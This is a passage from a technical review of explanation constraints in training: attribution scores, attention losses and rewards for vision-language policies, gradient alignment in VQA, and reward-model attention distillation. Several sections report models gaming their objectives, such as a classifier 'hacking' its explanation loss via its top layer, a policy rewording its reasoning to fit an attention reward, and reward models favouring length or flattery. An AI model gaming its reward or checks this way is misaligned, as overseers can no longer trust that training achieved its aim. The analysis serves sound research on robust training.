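Suppose a test uses the score to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output stays constant and that it changes by at least $\varepsilon$. Its specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both in the worst case over models. The theorem states that

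$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which someone could achieve by tossing a coin and ignoring the score.

The proof shows that any behaviour near the input is compatible with any score. One can leave the function unchanged within the range and change it outside until the path from the baseline adds up to the desired total. For example, $g$ has a slope of −4 at $x=1$, but its score from 0 is zero. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which gives the right answer for small enough changes because it depends only on the function near the input.

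A worst-case result might not describe trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the scores predicted which features mattered. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients did clearly better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. However, the image tests changed single pixels, whereas a mask normally covers a whole patch, whose effect should be easier to detect.

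Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. They calculate that, for ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output over 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input. Testing a marked word that has a few realistic substitutes takes only a few runs.

A score that can't diagnose a finished model may still be useful in training, because a penalty applies to thousands of inputs and the theorem concerns only one. Suppose a smooth model's integrated gradients for a feature were zero at every possible input, with the baseline fixed. Along any line from the baseline, the gradient with respect to that feature would have to integrate to zero up to every point, which is possible only if it is zero along the whole line. The model would then be globally invariant to the feature. For $g$, the dependence cancels at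 $x=1$, where the score from 0 is zero, but shows up at $x=0.5$, where the score is 1.

Training covers only a sample of inputs. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) shows that satisfying a constraint exactly on the sample guarantees only a bound on the average violation on other inputs, and it leaves open which constraints carry over to them. Training on attribution scores also creates a danger that using them for diagnosis does not, because it favors models with low scores, and the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that some of these models still rely on the feature. Text classifiers provide some evidence on whether training finds such models in practice.

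### Text classifiers trained on human highlights

For text, researchers often ask people to highlight the words that justify a label, then train the classifier so that its attribution scores match the highlights. This method, called explanation regularisation, rewards high scores on the highlighted words as well as penalising high scores elsewhere.

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, trained the language model BigBird to classify short film reviews from the SST dataset. They tried three kinds of score and six ways of measuring the mismatch with the highlights. One score was input × gradient, which multiplies a token's embedding by its gradient. It needs only one backward pass, but it isn't complete and, like the plain gradient, it misses the cubic decoy.

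None of the eighteen combinations significantly improved accuracy on SST itself. On other collections of reviews, some improved it considerably and others reduced it. The table shows two of them, with averages over three runs.

| Training | SST (in distribution) | Amazon (out) | Yelp (out) | Long film reviews (out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
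| Input × gradient, ranking only | 94.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

The ranking version requires only that highlighted words score higher than the rest. It was the worst of the three versions on reviews. But it was the best of all eighteen at judging whether one sentence follows from another on unfamiliar data, raising the F1 score from 46.2% to 55.3%. Results on SST would not have predicted either outcome.

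Joshi and colleagues also tested directly whether the output follows the evidence, using film reviews edited to reverse their meaning. With the absolute-error version, the share of reviews that the model classified correctly both before and after editing rose from 73.9% to 81.5%. On a similar test with pairs of sentences, the share rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) re-examined the question in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, using the same kind of model and training data but fifteen runs instead of three. They also trained models under a hard limit on the mismatch between attribution scores and the highlights, so that training could not fit the labels at the expense of the explanation term. They used attention rollout, which combines attention weights from all layers, as well as input × gradient. The table gives F1 scores.

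| Training | SST (in distribution) | Long film reviews (out) | Yelp (out) | IMDB (out) | Amazon (out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4% | 91.0% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 83.9% |
| Input × gradient, penalty | 94.1% | 91.1% | 94.7% | 91.3% | 84.3% |
| Rollout, penalty | 94.1% | 92.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 84.2% |
| Input × gradient, hard limit | 91.6% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Rollout, hard limit | 91.1% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 89.2% | 81.4% |

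For input × gradient, the gain on long film reviews shrank from 5.7 points in the earlier study to 0.1. The studies use different measures, but chance more likely explains the drop, because models trained on labels alone vary widely in performance on these reviews. Ferreira and colleagues found that the penalties helped mainly by making unusually bad runs rarer.

They then checked whether the models had come to rely on the highlighted words by measuring how well various attribution scores picked out those words. Random scores would get 50. With the ordinary penalty, the result for input × gradient rose only from 50.7 to 53.8, so training had barely reduced the mismatch it was meant to reduce. When the penalty applied to attention in the top layer, the result for that attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6, but the result for DecompX, a method that follows information through every layer, stayed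 at about 58. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model had "hacked" the explanation loss by changing its top layer and leaving the computation below it largely unchanged.

The hard limit had a deeper effect. With rollout, the DecompX score rose from 58.5 to 76.9, and scores from other methods that cover the whole network rose too. These models probably did rely more on the highlighted words, but they were worse at classifying reviews, both in and out of distribution. This may be because the target gives every highlighted word the same weight and all other words none, even though unhighlighted words such as "not" or "but" can matter.

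So the ordinary penalty's modest gains don't seem to come from greater reliance on the evidence. But the check is indirect, because DecompX and the others are also attribution methods. Agreement among them can't replace changing the words and seeing whether the answer changes.

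## Constraints on attention

Ferreira and colleagues' classifier could satisfy its explanation loss mainly by changing its top-layer attention, because an attention weight describes only one step inside the model. How much that step affects the answer depends on other quantities, which a constraint on attention does not restrict.

### Weight and contribution

A language model processes its input in layers, and in each layer several attention heads carry information from one token to another. To update a token, a head compares that token's query vector $q$ with the key vector $k_p$ of every token $p$ it can see. It turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the tokens' value vectors $v_p$ in those proportions:

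$$\alpha_p=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_p/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_p \alpha_p v_p$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. In most current language models, a token can see only itself and the tokens before it. Models that accept images cut them into patches and treat each patch as a token, so researchers can draw the attention weights as a map over the image.

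Attention weights don't account for the lengths of the value vectors. Suppose a decoy has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 10, while the evidence has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.5. The decoy contributes a vector of length 1.0 to the head's output, and the evidence contributes one of length 0.45. The evidence has nine times the decoy's weight, but its contribution is less than half as long. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. This measure can also mislead, because later layers may ignore the vector's direction or another vector may cancel it.

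After the first layer, each token's state also contains information from other tokens, so trained attention can look right while the decision rests on other tokens. Suppose a decoy comes before the evidence in the prompt, and in the first layer the evidence's position takes 70% of its new content from the decoy. If the last token gives that position all its attention in the second layer, the attention map looks perfect, but most of what the last token receives came from the decoy. (This example ignores residual connections, which add each token's old state to the new one.)

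### Losses and rewards

A developer can train attention with a loss or with a reward, and the two act on the model differently.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026), a method for training models to answer questions about images, uses a loss in its first stage. It adds a special token before the answer and measures the total attention $s$ that this token gives to the image patches marked as relevant. The loss is

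$$-\tau\log s-(1-\tau)\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest at $s=\tau$. With $\tau=0.8$, the token should give 80% of its attention to the evidence. If nobody has marked the evidence, a developer can instead penalise the distance between the model's attention weights and those of a teacher model. Either way, training adjusts the queries and keys directly, and neither loss limits the value vectors.

To constrain attention with a reward, the developer measures attention while the model writes a response and adds the result to that response's score. The model can then earn the reward by attending differently or by writing different words.

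### Whether attention explains a decision

The main dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions concerned recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that reads one token at a time. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights mostly fail to explain these models' predictions.

One premise is that an explanation should agree with other measures of which words matter. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, so the two can't both be good measures. Their result doesn't show which one is wrong, and a gradient gives the cubic decoy no importance.

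The other premise is that if attention explains a prediction, very different attention should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace found very different sets of attention weights that gave equivalent predictions, so a prediction can be compatible with several incompatible accounts of which words mattered. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the objection that changing the weights without retraining the model can bias tests of this kind. Weights that would give the same prediction aren't necessarily weights the model would ever compute.

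In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests:

- Give every word equal attention. If accuracy doesn't fall, the task doesn't need attention and the weights have little to explain.
- Train the same model from several random starting points. This shows how much the weights vary by chance, and so how unusual an alternative set really is.
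- Freeze the weights from a trained model and use them in a simpler one. If they help, they carry information about which words matter.
- Train a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention.

Some models could be trained to have reliably different attention, but their attention weights did poorly in the simpler model. The ordinary weights contained useful information that the alternatives lacked, so Jain and Wallace had not ruled out attention as an explanation. But attention weights can contain useful information about a word even if the model doesn't rely on that word.

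Wiegreffe and Pinter also defend only attention that develops in ordinary training. They could sometimes train a model to make the same predictions with different attention. This is less reassuring for anyone who wants to constrain attention, because a model could satisfy a loss on attention without changing its predictions.

Attention in current models has some connection with behaviour. In *VAttnPO*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. They picked out the words in each response that attended most to the relevant part of the image, then hid those words from the rest of the model. This lowered the probability of the model's original answer more than hiding the same number of other words from similar positions. They still treat attention as a proxy that needs testing, not as a measure of cause, which seems right. Attention to the wrong part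 of an input can reveal a problem, as *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, but a model can have a problem even when it attends to the right part.

### Attention hacking in reward models

*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) applied an attention loss to a reward model. Zang uses "attention hacking" to mean wrong scores caused by badly distributed attention.

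The diagnosis comes mainly from a masking test. Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless assistant responses, then divided each test sequence (a prompt and a response) into ten equal parts and masked them one after another from the front. Accuracy held until about 80% of the sequence was masked, then dropped sharply. When the model was wrong, its attention also tended to jump towards the end of the sequence, whereas it built up more steadily when the model was right.

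Zang concludes that the reward model neglects the prompt and attributes this to one-directional attention. Both claims are doubtful. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so masking the prompt or deleting the mathematics questions can lower accuracy only slightly even if the model uses the prompt when it is present. One-directional attention prevents earlier tokens from attending to later ones, but the model computes its score from the last token, which can attend to the entire prompt.

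Zang also objects that the reward model scores the two responses separately, so no token in one response can attend to a token in the other. The proposed remedy, interaction distillation, uses a teacher model that processes both prompt-response sequences together, with attention running in both directions. The teacher is DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, which Zang first trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another.

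During training, Zang uses the reward model's queries and keys to calculate the attention it would have if it too could see everything. Write $A$ for the teacher's weights and $\hat A$ for these simulated ones, with $c$ for the chosen sequence, $r$ for the rejected one and $l$ for their lengths. The loss for one layer is

$$L_{\mathrm{ID}}=\frac14\left(\frac{\|A_{cc}-\hat A_{cc}\|_2}{l_c}+\frac{\|A_{rr}-\hat A_{rr}\|_2}{l_r}+\frac{\|A_{cr}-\hat A_{cr}\|_2}{l_c}+\frac{\|A_{rc}-\hat A_{rc}\|_2}{l_r}\right)$$

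where $A_{cr}$, for example, holds the attention from the chosen sequence to the rejected one. Training minimises $L_{\mathrm{BT}}+\eta L_{\mathrm{ID}}$. This takes only about 5% longer per batch, and the finished reward model scores responses one at a time as before.

That last feature is convenient, but it means the loss mostly constrains attention that doesn't directly affect the score. By default, Zang matches only the top layer. In that layer, only the last token's weights directly affect the score, but the loss covers the weights of every token. It also covers attention between the two responses, which doesn't exist when the model scores a single response. Matching these weights can still change the score indirectly, through the layers below and through the matrices that produce the queries and keys. But a close match to the teacher would be weak evidence about which tokens the score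 depends on.

Zang then trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using either the distilled reward model or an ordinary Bradley-Terry one. Both reward models were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. GPT-4o compared the two policies' responses in five rounds of 100 samples per task. The table gives the average counts per round for the policy trained with the distilled reward model.

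| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate without ties | Ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 37 | 39 | 24 | 60.7% | 56.5% |
| Harmless dialogue | 42 | 36 | 22 | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 49 | 21 | 30 | 62.0% | 59.5% |

Zang reports the win rates without ties, which makes the advantage look larger, but it is still clear when ties count as half a win. On two benchmarks unlike the training data, the distilled reward model averaged 68.1% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for the ordinary one. The strongest competing method was InfoRM, which limits how much information the reward model can use. Against a policy trained with InfoRM, the win rates without ties were 56.8%, 57.6% and 52.7%.

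The ablations don't include a teacher with random attention, so they don't establish that better attention caused these gains. The closest comparison uses a version of DeBERTa that had not learned the sentence task. With this teacher, the win rate against the ordinary reward model fell from 60.7% to 54.1% on helpful dialogue and from 65.6% to 61.3% on harmless dialogue, so the teacher's training helped. But most of the advantage on harmless dialogue remained without that training, so part of the benefit could come from any extra constraint that stops the reward model from fitting its data too closely.

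Zang's main results also don't include a repeat of the masking test on the distilled model, so it is unclear whether the loss corrected the fault it was meant to correct. They don't include separate tests of proxies such as length either. A judge like GPT-4o may favour some of the same proxies as the reward model, so a higher win rate can't replace those proxy tests.

### Attention rewards for policies

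In 2026, several groups applied attention rewards or losses to policies that answer questions about images. They trained on questions with known answers, so the main reward was for correctness and did not come from a preference model. Their results bear on whether a policy can learn to use its evidence, but they don't show what would happen if the main reward could be hacked. Most groups built on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

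*Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EASE, a method that adds a loss to move attention towards marked evidence. The loss applies only to correct responses, because attention in wrong ones may be a poor guide. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 80.9 over eleven benchmarks with EASE, compared with 78.4 for a GRPO variant without the attention loss. The gains on two other models were 2.9 and 3.1 points.

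*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each image patch contributes to the model's output, not just how much attention it receives. For each patch, the researchers multiply the attention weight by the value vector and calculate how much the result directly raises the score of the word the model is about to write. The reward is the share of these contributions that comes from inside a marked box. The contribution measure identifies important pixels better than raw attention does. In one test on image captions, the researchers removed the 30% of pixels that each measure ranked highest. On a scale where the original image scores 100 and a blank one scores 0, the model's confidence in its original caption fell to 50 with the contribution measure and to 74 with raw attention.

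Gong and colleagues also added noise to the images, which tests reliance more directly. Strong noise in the relevant region lowered the trained model's accuracy by about 25 points and the original model's by about 20. Equally strong noise elsewhere lowered both by about 15 points. The trained model apparently relied more on the evidence. However, it had also received ordinary training that the original model had not, so the attention reward may not explain the whole difference. Their measure also leaves out indirect effects, and in later layers a patch's state already contains information from other patches.

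Both methods have a further loophole, because they depend only on how attention or contributions are divided within the image. If the model's attention to every part of the image fell by a factor of 100, the EASE loss would not change. A policy could therefore keep this loss low while answering almost entirely from the text of the question.

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, let the policy's own reasoning determine where it should attend. Their method, Self-Saliency, divides the reasoning into steps, and a second model finds the objects that each step mentions. For each step that describes the image, the score is

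$$\phi=\frac{\text{average attention to the patches showing those objects}}{\text{highest attention to any patch}}$$

They measured attention in only two heads, chosen because high scores there were associated with correct answers. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with this reward and tested it on 25 benchmarks. They also tested versions trained with rewards for attention to other regions, and their own reimplementations of earlier methods.

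| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No attention reward | 63.5 |
| Attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre | 63.4 |
| Attention to objects named in the question | 63.3 |
| EASE, reimplemented | 62.9 |
| Saliency-R1, reimplemented | 63.6 |
| Self-Saliency | 64.3 |

Self-Saliency gained 0.8 points over the same training without an attention reward and did better on 16 of the 25 benchmarks. But on HallusionBench, a test of hallucinations and visual illusions, accuracy fell from 63.2% for the original model to 57.1% after training without the attention reward and 55.7% with it. The earlier methods did almost no better than training without an attention reward. Different training data or tuning could explain why Berger and colleagues did not reproduce the original papers' gains, but EASE had gained 2.5 points on this same model.

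After training, the policy's responses averaged 150 tokens, down from 230, and referred to larger regions of the image. To separate changes in attention from changes in wording, Berger and colleagues gave the same fixed texts to the model before and after training. In the two rewarded heads, the share of image attention that fell on the mentioned objects was 46.2% both times. Across all heads in that layer, it rose from 61.2% to 62.1%. They conclude that training had mainly changed the policy's text to fit its existing attention.

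This is at least a mild form of gaming. The reward was supposed to make the policy attend to what it described, but the policy mostly learned to change its descriptions to match its existing attention. That need not be a bad outcome, since Berger and colleagues also wanted the reasoning to mention things visible in the image, and accuracy did rise. The comparisons in the table fit this explanation, because the gain appeared only when the policy could change the target by changing its words. But the result can't support the claim that the reward redirected attention in the heads it measured.

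The second stage of *Faithful-MR1* makes it harder to earn the reward through wording alone. It masks the relevant part of the image, finds the words in the response whose probabilities change, and rewards correct responses in which those words attend to the image at least about twice as strongly as the others. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average score over seven benchmarks was 51.3, compared with 47.9 for GRPO alone. The reward accounted for 2.1 points of the gain, and the attention loss and extra training data accounted for the rest. A policy could still raise the attention ratio by attending less to the image while writing the other words.

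Too much weight on this reward made a smaller model less robust, measured as the share of problems it solved in all ten visual versions divided by its average accuracy. A weight of 0.1 raised robustness by 1.6 points, to 37.7, but a weight of 1 lowered it below the level without the reward. The attention loss showed the same pattern.

Zheng and colleagues use attention to divide credit among the words of a response, without rewarding attention itself. They compare each word's attention with a reference pattern, which is the model's attention when it is given the correct answer. The adjustments to credit sum to zero, so a response's average credit still depends only on whether it is correct. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the average over six benchmarks rose from 71.0 with GRPO to 73.5, and the gain disappeared when they shuffled the image patches in the reference pattern. On two other models, the gains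 were only 0.9 and 0.6 points.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, use the reward to train attention, without marking evidence or using the correct answer directly as a guide. Their loss moves the model towards the attention patterns that produced responses with above-average reward and away from those that produced responses with below-average reward. On V*, a test of finding small details in images, accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 68.6% for GRPO, and the method also did better on the other seven image benchmarks. It works without annotations because the reward for a correct answer is reliable. If a reward model favoured length or flattery, the same loss would strengthen the attention patterns that helped the policy produce them.

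## Whether the gains come from using the right evidence

A constraint on reliance can raise accuracy without making a model use the evidence any better. Every extra loss term also acts as a regulariser, making the model fit its training data less closely. That alone can improve accuracy when a proxy no longer accompanies the right answer in the test data. The large effect of weight decay in tests of gradient penalties was one sign of this.

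The most direct test comes from visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about images. The image is the evidence, but a model can often guess the answer from the first few words of the question. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, note that about 40% of questions beginning with "what sport" have the answer "tennis".

### Aligning gradients with human annotations

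Two methods, HINT and SCR, are meant to make a model rely on the image by training its gradients to match human annotations. Both fine-tune UpDn, a network that receives the features of up to 36 objects found in the image and picks an answer from a fixed list.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used annotations from people who had answered questions about blurred images by sharpening the parts they needed. An object scores highly if people sharpened the area inside its box more than the area outside. The network's own score for object $k$ is $\alpha_k$, the gradient of the right answer's score with respect to the object's features, summed over those features. The two kinds of score have different scales, so HINT compares only the rankings:

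$$L_{\mathrm{HINT}}=\sum_{(j,k)\in M}|\alpha_j-\alpha_k|+\lambda L_{\mathrm{task}}$$

where $M$ contains every pair of objects that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. With annotations for about 6% of the data, accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a dataset designed to defeat guessing from the question, rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to attention weights left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues also hid objects one at a time and found that the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with attention.

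SCR, short for self-critical reasoning, doesn't need a full ranking. Wu and Mooney supply a set $I$ of objects that probably matter, and require at least one of them to influence the right answer $a^*$ as much as any object outside the set does:

$$L_{\mathrm{infl}}=\min_{i\in I}\sum_{j\notin I}\max\big(S(a^*,v_j)-S(a^*,v_i),\,0\big)$$

Here $S(a,v)$ is the summed gradient of answer $a$'s probability with respect to object $v$. A second term deals with wrong answers that draw on the right object. In their example, a network asked what a man is eating answers "hot dog", the more common answer in training, although it links "banana" to the banana in the picture. For the set $B$ of up to five wrong answers that the network prefers to the right one, the term is

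$$L_{\mathrm{crit}}=\sum_{a\in B}w(a)\big(S(a,v^*)-S(a^*,v^*)\big)$$

where $v^*$ is the object that $L_{\mathrm{infl}}$ selects and $w(a)$ is larger for answers whose meaning is further from the right one. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 49.5% when the object sets came from people's written explanations. It still reached 48.5% when a program simply took the nouns from the question and answer. Those automatic sets contained only a little over half of the objects in the human-derived ones, which in hindsight was a clue that the quality of the cues didn't matter much.

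### Random cues worked as well

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated both methods with deliberately bad cues. For irrelevant cues, they replaced each human score $s$ with $1-s$, so HINT trained the network to rank the objects in the reverse of the human order. For random cues, they drew each score uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives averages over five runs. VQA-CPv2 was made from VQAv2, whose answer frequencies are similar in training and validation.

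| Fine-tuning | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random cues | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
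| Penalty without cues | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

Drawing new random scores in every epoch made no difference either. The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant. That doesn't prove the versions are equal, but the gaps were 0.2 points or less, so the human cues can account for little of the gain. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. With HINT, the human-cue version agreed with the others on 90–92% of questions, while the others agreed among themselves on 94–97%. So the human cues changed the network slightly but didn't make it more accurate overall.

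The last row of the table is a penalty that Shrestha and colleagues designed to use no information about the image at all:

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(p,a)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p,\mathbf 0)$$

where $p$ holds the network's scores for all the answers, $a$ holds the correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for this task. The second term pushes every score towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data was enough to reach 48.9%. Exactly how it works is less clear. A network that fully minimised this loss would shrink all its scores by the same factor, $1/(1+\lambda)$, and its top answer would stay the same. The gain therefore probably comes from what the network loses during a short period of fine-tuning.

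Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether correct answers were grounded in the right evidence, counting an answer as grounded if the object with the largest gradient was among the three that people considered most relevant. By this measure, only 29.8% of correct answers were grounded with HINT and 19.8% with SCR, even with human cues. These were the best results among the versions of each method, so the human cues had some effect on the gradients. But the measure also depends on gradients, so it can miss evidence the model relies on.

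### Why forgetting pays on this test

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017), which introduced VQA-CP, grouped questions by their first few words and their answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In the first version of the dataset, the most common answer to questions beginning "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A model that has memorised the training frequencies will therefore do badly on the test.

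A model can score better without looking at the image. Suppose 80% of the answers to some type of yes/no question are "no" in training and 80% are "yes" in the test. A model that always answers "no" scores 20% on the test. It would gain 30 points by ignoring the training frequencies and guessing at random, and 60 by reversing them and always answering "yes".

The gains of HINT and SCR fit this account closely. "No" is the more common answer in VQA-CPv2's training data and "yes" in its test data. On yes/no questions, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and 70.3% with SCR, and random cues did slightly better than human ones. On questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, accuracy rose by less than one point with either method. SCR's overall accuracy was the same with human and random cues, but on this last group of questions it scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random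 ones, so the human cues may have preserved something that random cues destroyed.

On VQAv2, where the training frequencies remain a good guide, every version in the table lowered accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small improvement there, but they continued training on all the questions, including those without annotations. When Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned only on annotated questions, as for VQA-CPv2, the improvement disappeared.

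Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that the problem extended well beyond these two methods. Answer frequencies in the VQA-CP test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set, and many methods relied on this, sometimes without their designers noticing. The dataset has no official validation set, so most researchers had chosen their settings on the test set, which favours the settings that best reverse the training frequencies. Simple baselines, one of which answered at random, beat the best published results on some types of question. Researchers would make the same mistake with a reward model if they tested it only on comparisons in which the shorter answer wins, because anything that weakened its preference for length would look like better judgment.

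### When correct masks do help

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accept that HINT and SCR usually fail to beat training without annotations, and their own experiments confirm it. They argue that the annotations can still help if training uses them differently. Their method, VisFIS, adds four terms to the task loss:

- The sufficiency term requires the right answer when the network sees only the relevant objects.
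- The uncertainty term requires nearly equal probabilities for all answers when it sees only the irrelevant ones.
- The invariance term penalises gradients on the irrelevant objects.
- The alignment term rewards similarity between the network's gradients and the human scores.

They tested it on three datasets, again with answer frequencies that differed between training and test. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks, and the other two contain photographs. In the table, "Random hiding" is a control that hides a new random selection of objects at each step and still requires the right answer.

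| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random hiding | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random masks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS passes the test that HINT and SCR failed, since random masks removed its whole gain. But a fixed random mask often hides the object that the question is about, and training the network to answer correctly anyway teaches it to guess. The poor result with random masks therefore shows that bad masks do harm, but not how much good ones help. Random hiding is a more informative comparison because it is a reasonable regulariser that needs no annotations, and VisFIS beat it by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI. With LXMERT, a stronger network, the gain over the best training without annotations was only about one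 point.

Ying and colleagues then gave random masks to one term at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when the sufficiency term had random masks, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. For the invariance term it was 44.2%, slightly higher than with correct masks. This raises doubts about gradient penalties, because the invariance term closely resembles the 2017 penalty of Ross and colleagues. Within VisFIS, at least, any benefit from the term did not depend on penalising the right objects. Even the sufficiency term owed much of its effect to regularisation, since it raised accuracy by 4.1 points when used alone and random hiding achieved 2.3 of those points.

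Across many trained models, accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under changed frequencies. They concede that adding their measures of reliance (sufficiency, invariance and uncertainty) did not improve the prediction. A model that scores better on such measures won't necessarily be more accurate when a proxy stops working.

### Whether the test required the image

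Another reply is that VQA-CPv2 cannot show whether grounding helps. Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* that if a test requires a model to use the relevant part of the image, the model should almost never answer correctly without it. They measured grounding by changing the objects in the input and observing the answer. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36% of questions correctly without good grounding and 14% correctly with it. Three other tests with shifted answer distributions had the same flaw.

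They therefore built a stricter test, GQA-AUG. It keeps the question but edits the image description the model receives so that the right answer changes, for example by turning a cat into a dog or a bird. UpDn answered 16.3% of questions correctly, and only 3.7% correctly without good grounding. They then retrained it on inputs corrected so that the relevant objects were always present and properly labelled. Accuracy rose to 64.4%, although the answer frequencies in training had not changed. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the corrected training inputs and the test inputs contain similar edits.

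Reich and Schultz don't dispute the random-cue result, and they agree that accuracy and grounding can each improve without the other. Their results show that using the image matters on a test that requires it, but they did not run HINT or SCR on GQA-AUG.

Their companion paper, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), does test these methods, and also finds flaws in the training data. The object detector supplied all the needed information for only 30% of GQA's training questions. Researchers usually mark an object as relevant if its box overlaps the right area, but more than half of the objects marked this way were irrelevant. The table gives UpDn's accuracy under changed frequencies on test questions whose input contained all the relevant objects.

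| Method | Ordinary inputs, overlap marks | Corrected inputs, overlap marks | Corrected inputs, exact marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 55.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Attention alignment | 55.3% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 66.4% | 68.8% |

Correcting the inputs helped more than any method did. The paper reports no results with random cues, so the small gains of HINT and SCR could still come from regularisation. The last two columns partly make up for this, because they differ only in how accurate the marks are. Exact marks added more than two points for VisFIS and attention alignment but less than one for HINT and SCR. Reich and Schultz also found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, whose questions depend less directly on labelled objects.

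### Controls for later claims

These results suggest four controls for anyone who claims that a constraint works by improving the use of evidence:

- Repeat the training with random masks and with inverted ones, keeping everything else the same. If a method has several terms, do this for each term, since VisFIS as a whole passed while its invariance term did not. Two of the 2026 studies of attention in image models ran related checks, Berger and colleagues with a fixed rectangle and Zheng and colleagues with shuffled image patches.
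- Compare the method with a regulariser of equal strength that uses no masks. One way to match strength is to lower training accuracy by the same amount. When Shrestha and colleagues applied their penalty to all the data, training accuracy fell to 75.7%, almost the same as with SCR, and test accuracy was 48.2%, within a point of SCR's.
- Report training accuracy, and accuracy on data where the proxy still works. A large drop suggests that the model has forgotten something useful. A small one can be the legitimate cost of giving up a proxy.
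- Measure reliance by a method that training did not use, preferably by changing the input. HINT with random cues raised the rank correlation between the network's gradients and human scores from 0.01 to 0.05, so even meaningless training can improve a gradient-based measure. Ying and colleagues trained on gradients because that worked best, but judged their explanations by hiding objects.

The test also has to be one that a model can't pass without the evidence, or these comparisons won't be very informative. Zang's attention loss for reward models hasn't yet been tested with most of these controls.

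## Restricting what a reward model may use

Most of the constraints described so far were tested on classifiers, or on policies trained with known answers. A reward model differs because it gives one score to a whole response, and only the gap between two scores matters. The gradient penalty needs only a small change to work here, but it doesn't cover the proxies that developers worry about most. Besides distilling attention, researchers have therefore restricted the model's internal representation, corrected its scores afterwards or changed its training data.

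### The gradient penalty for a reward model

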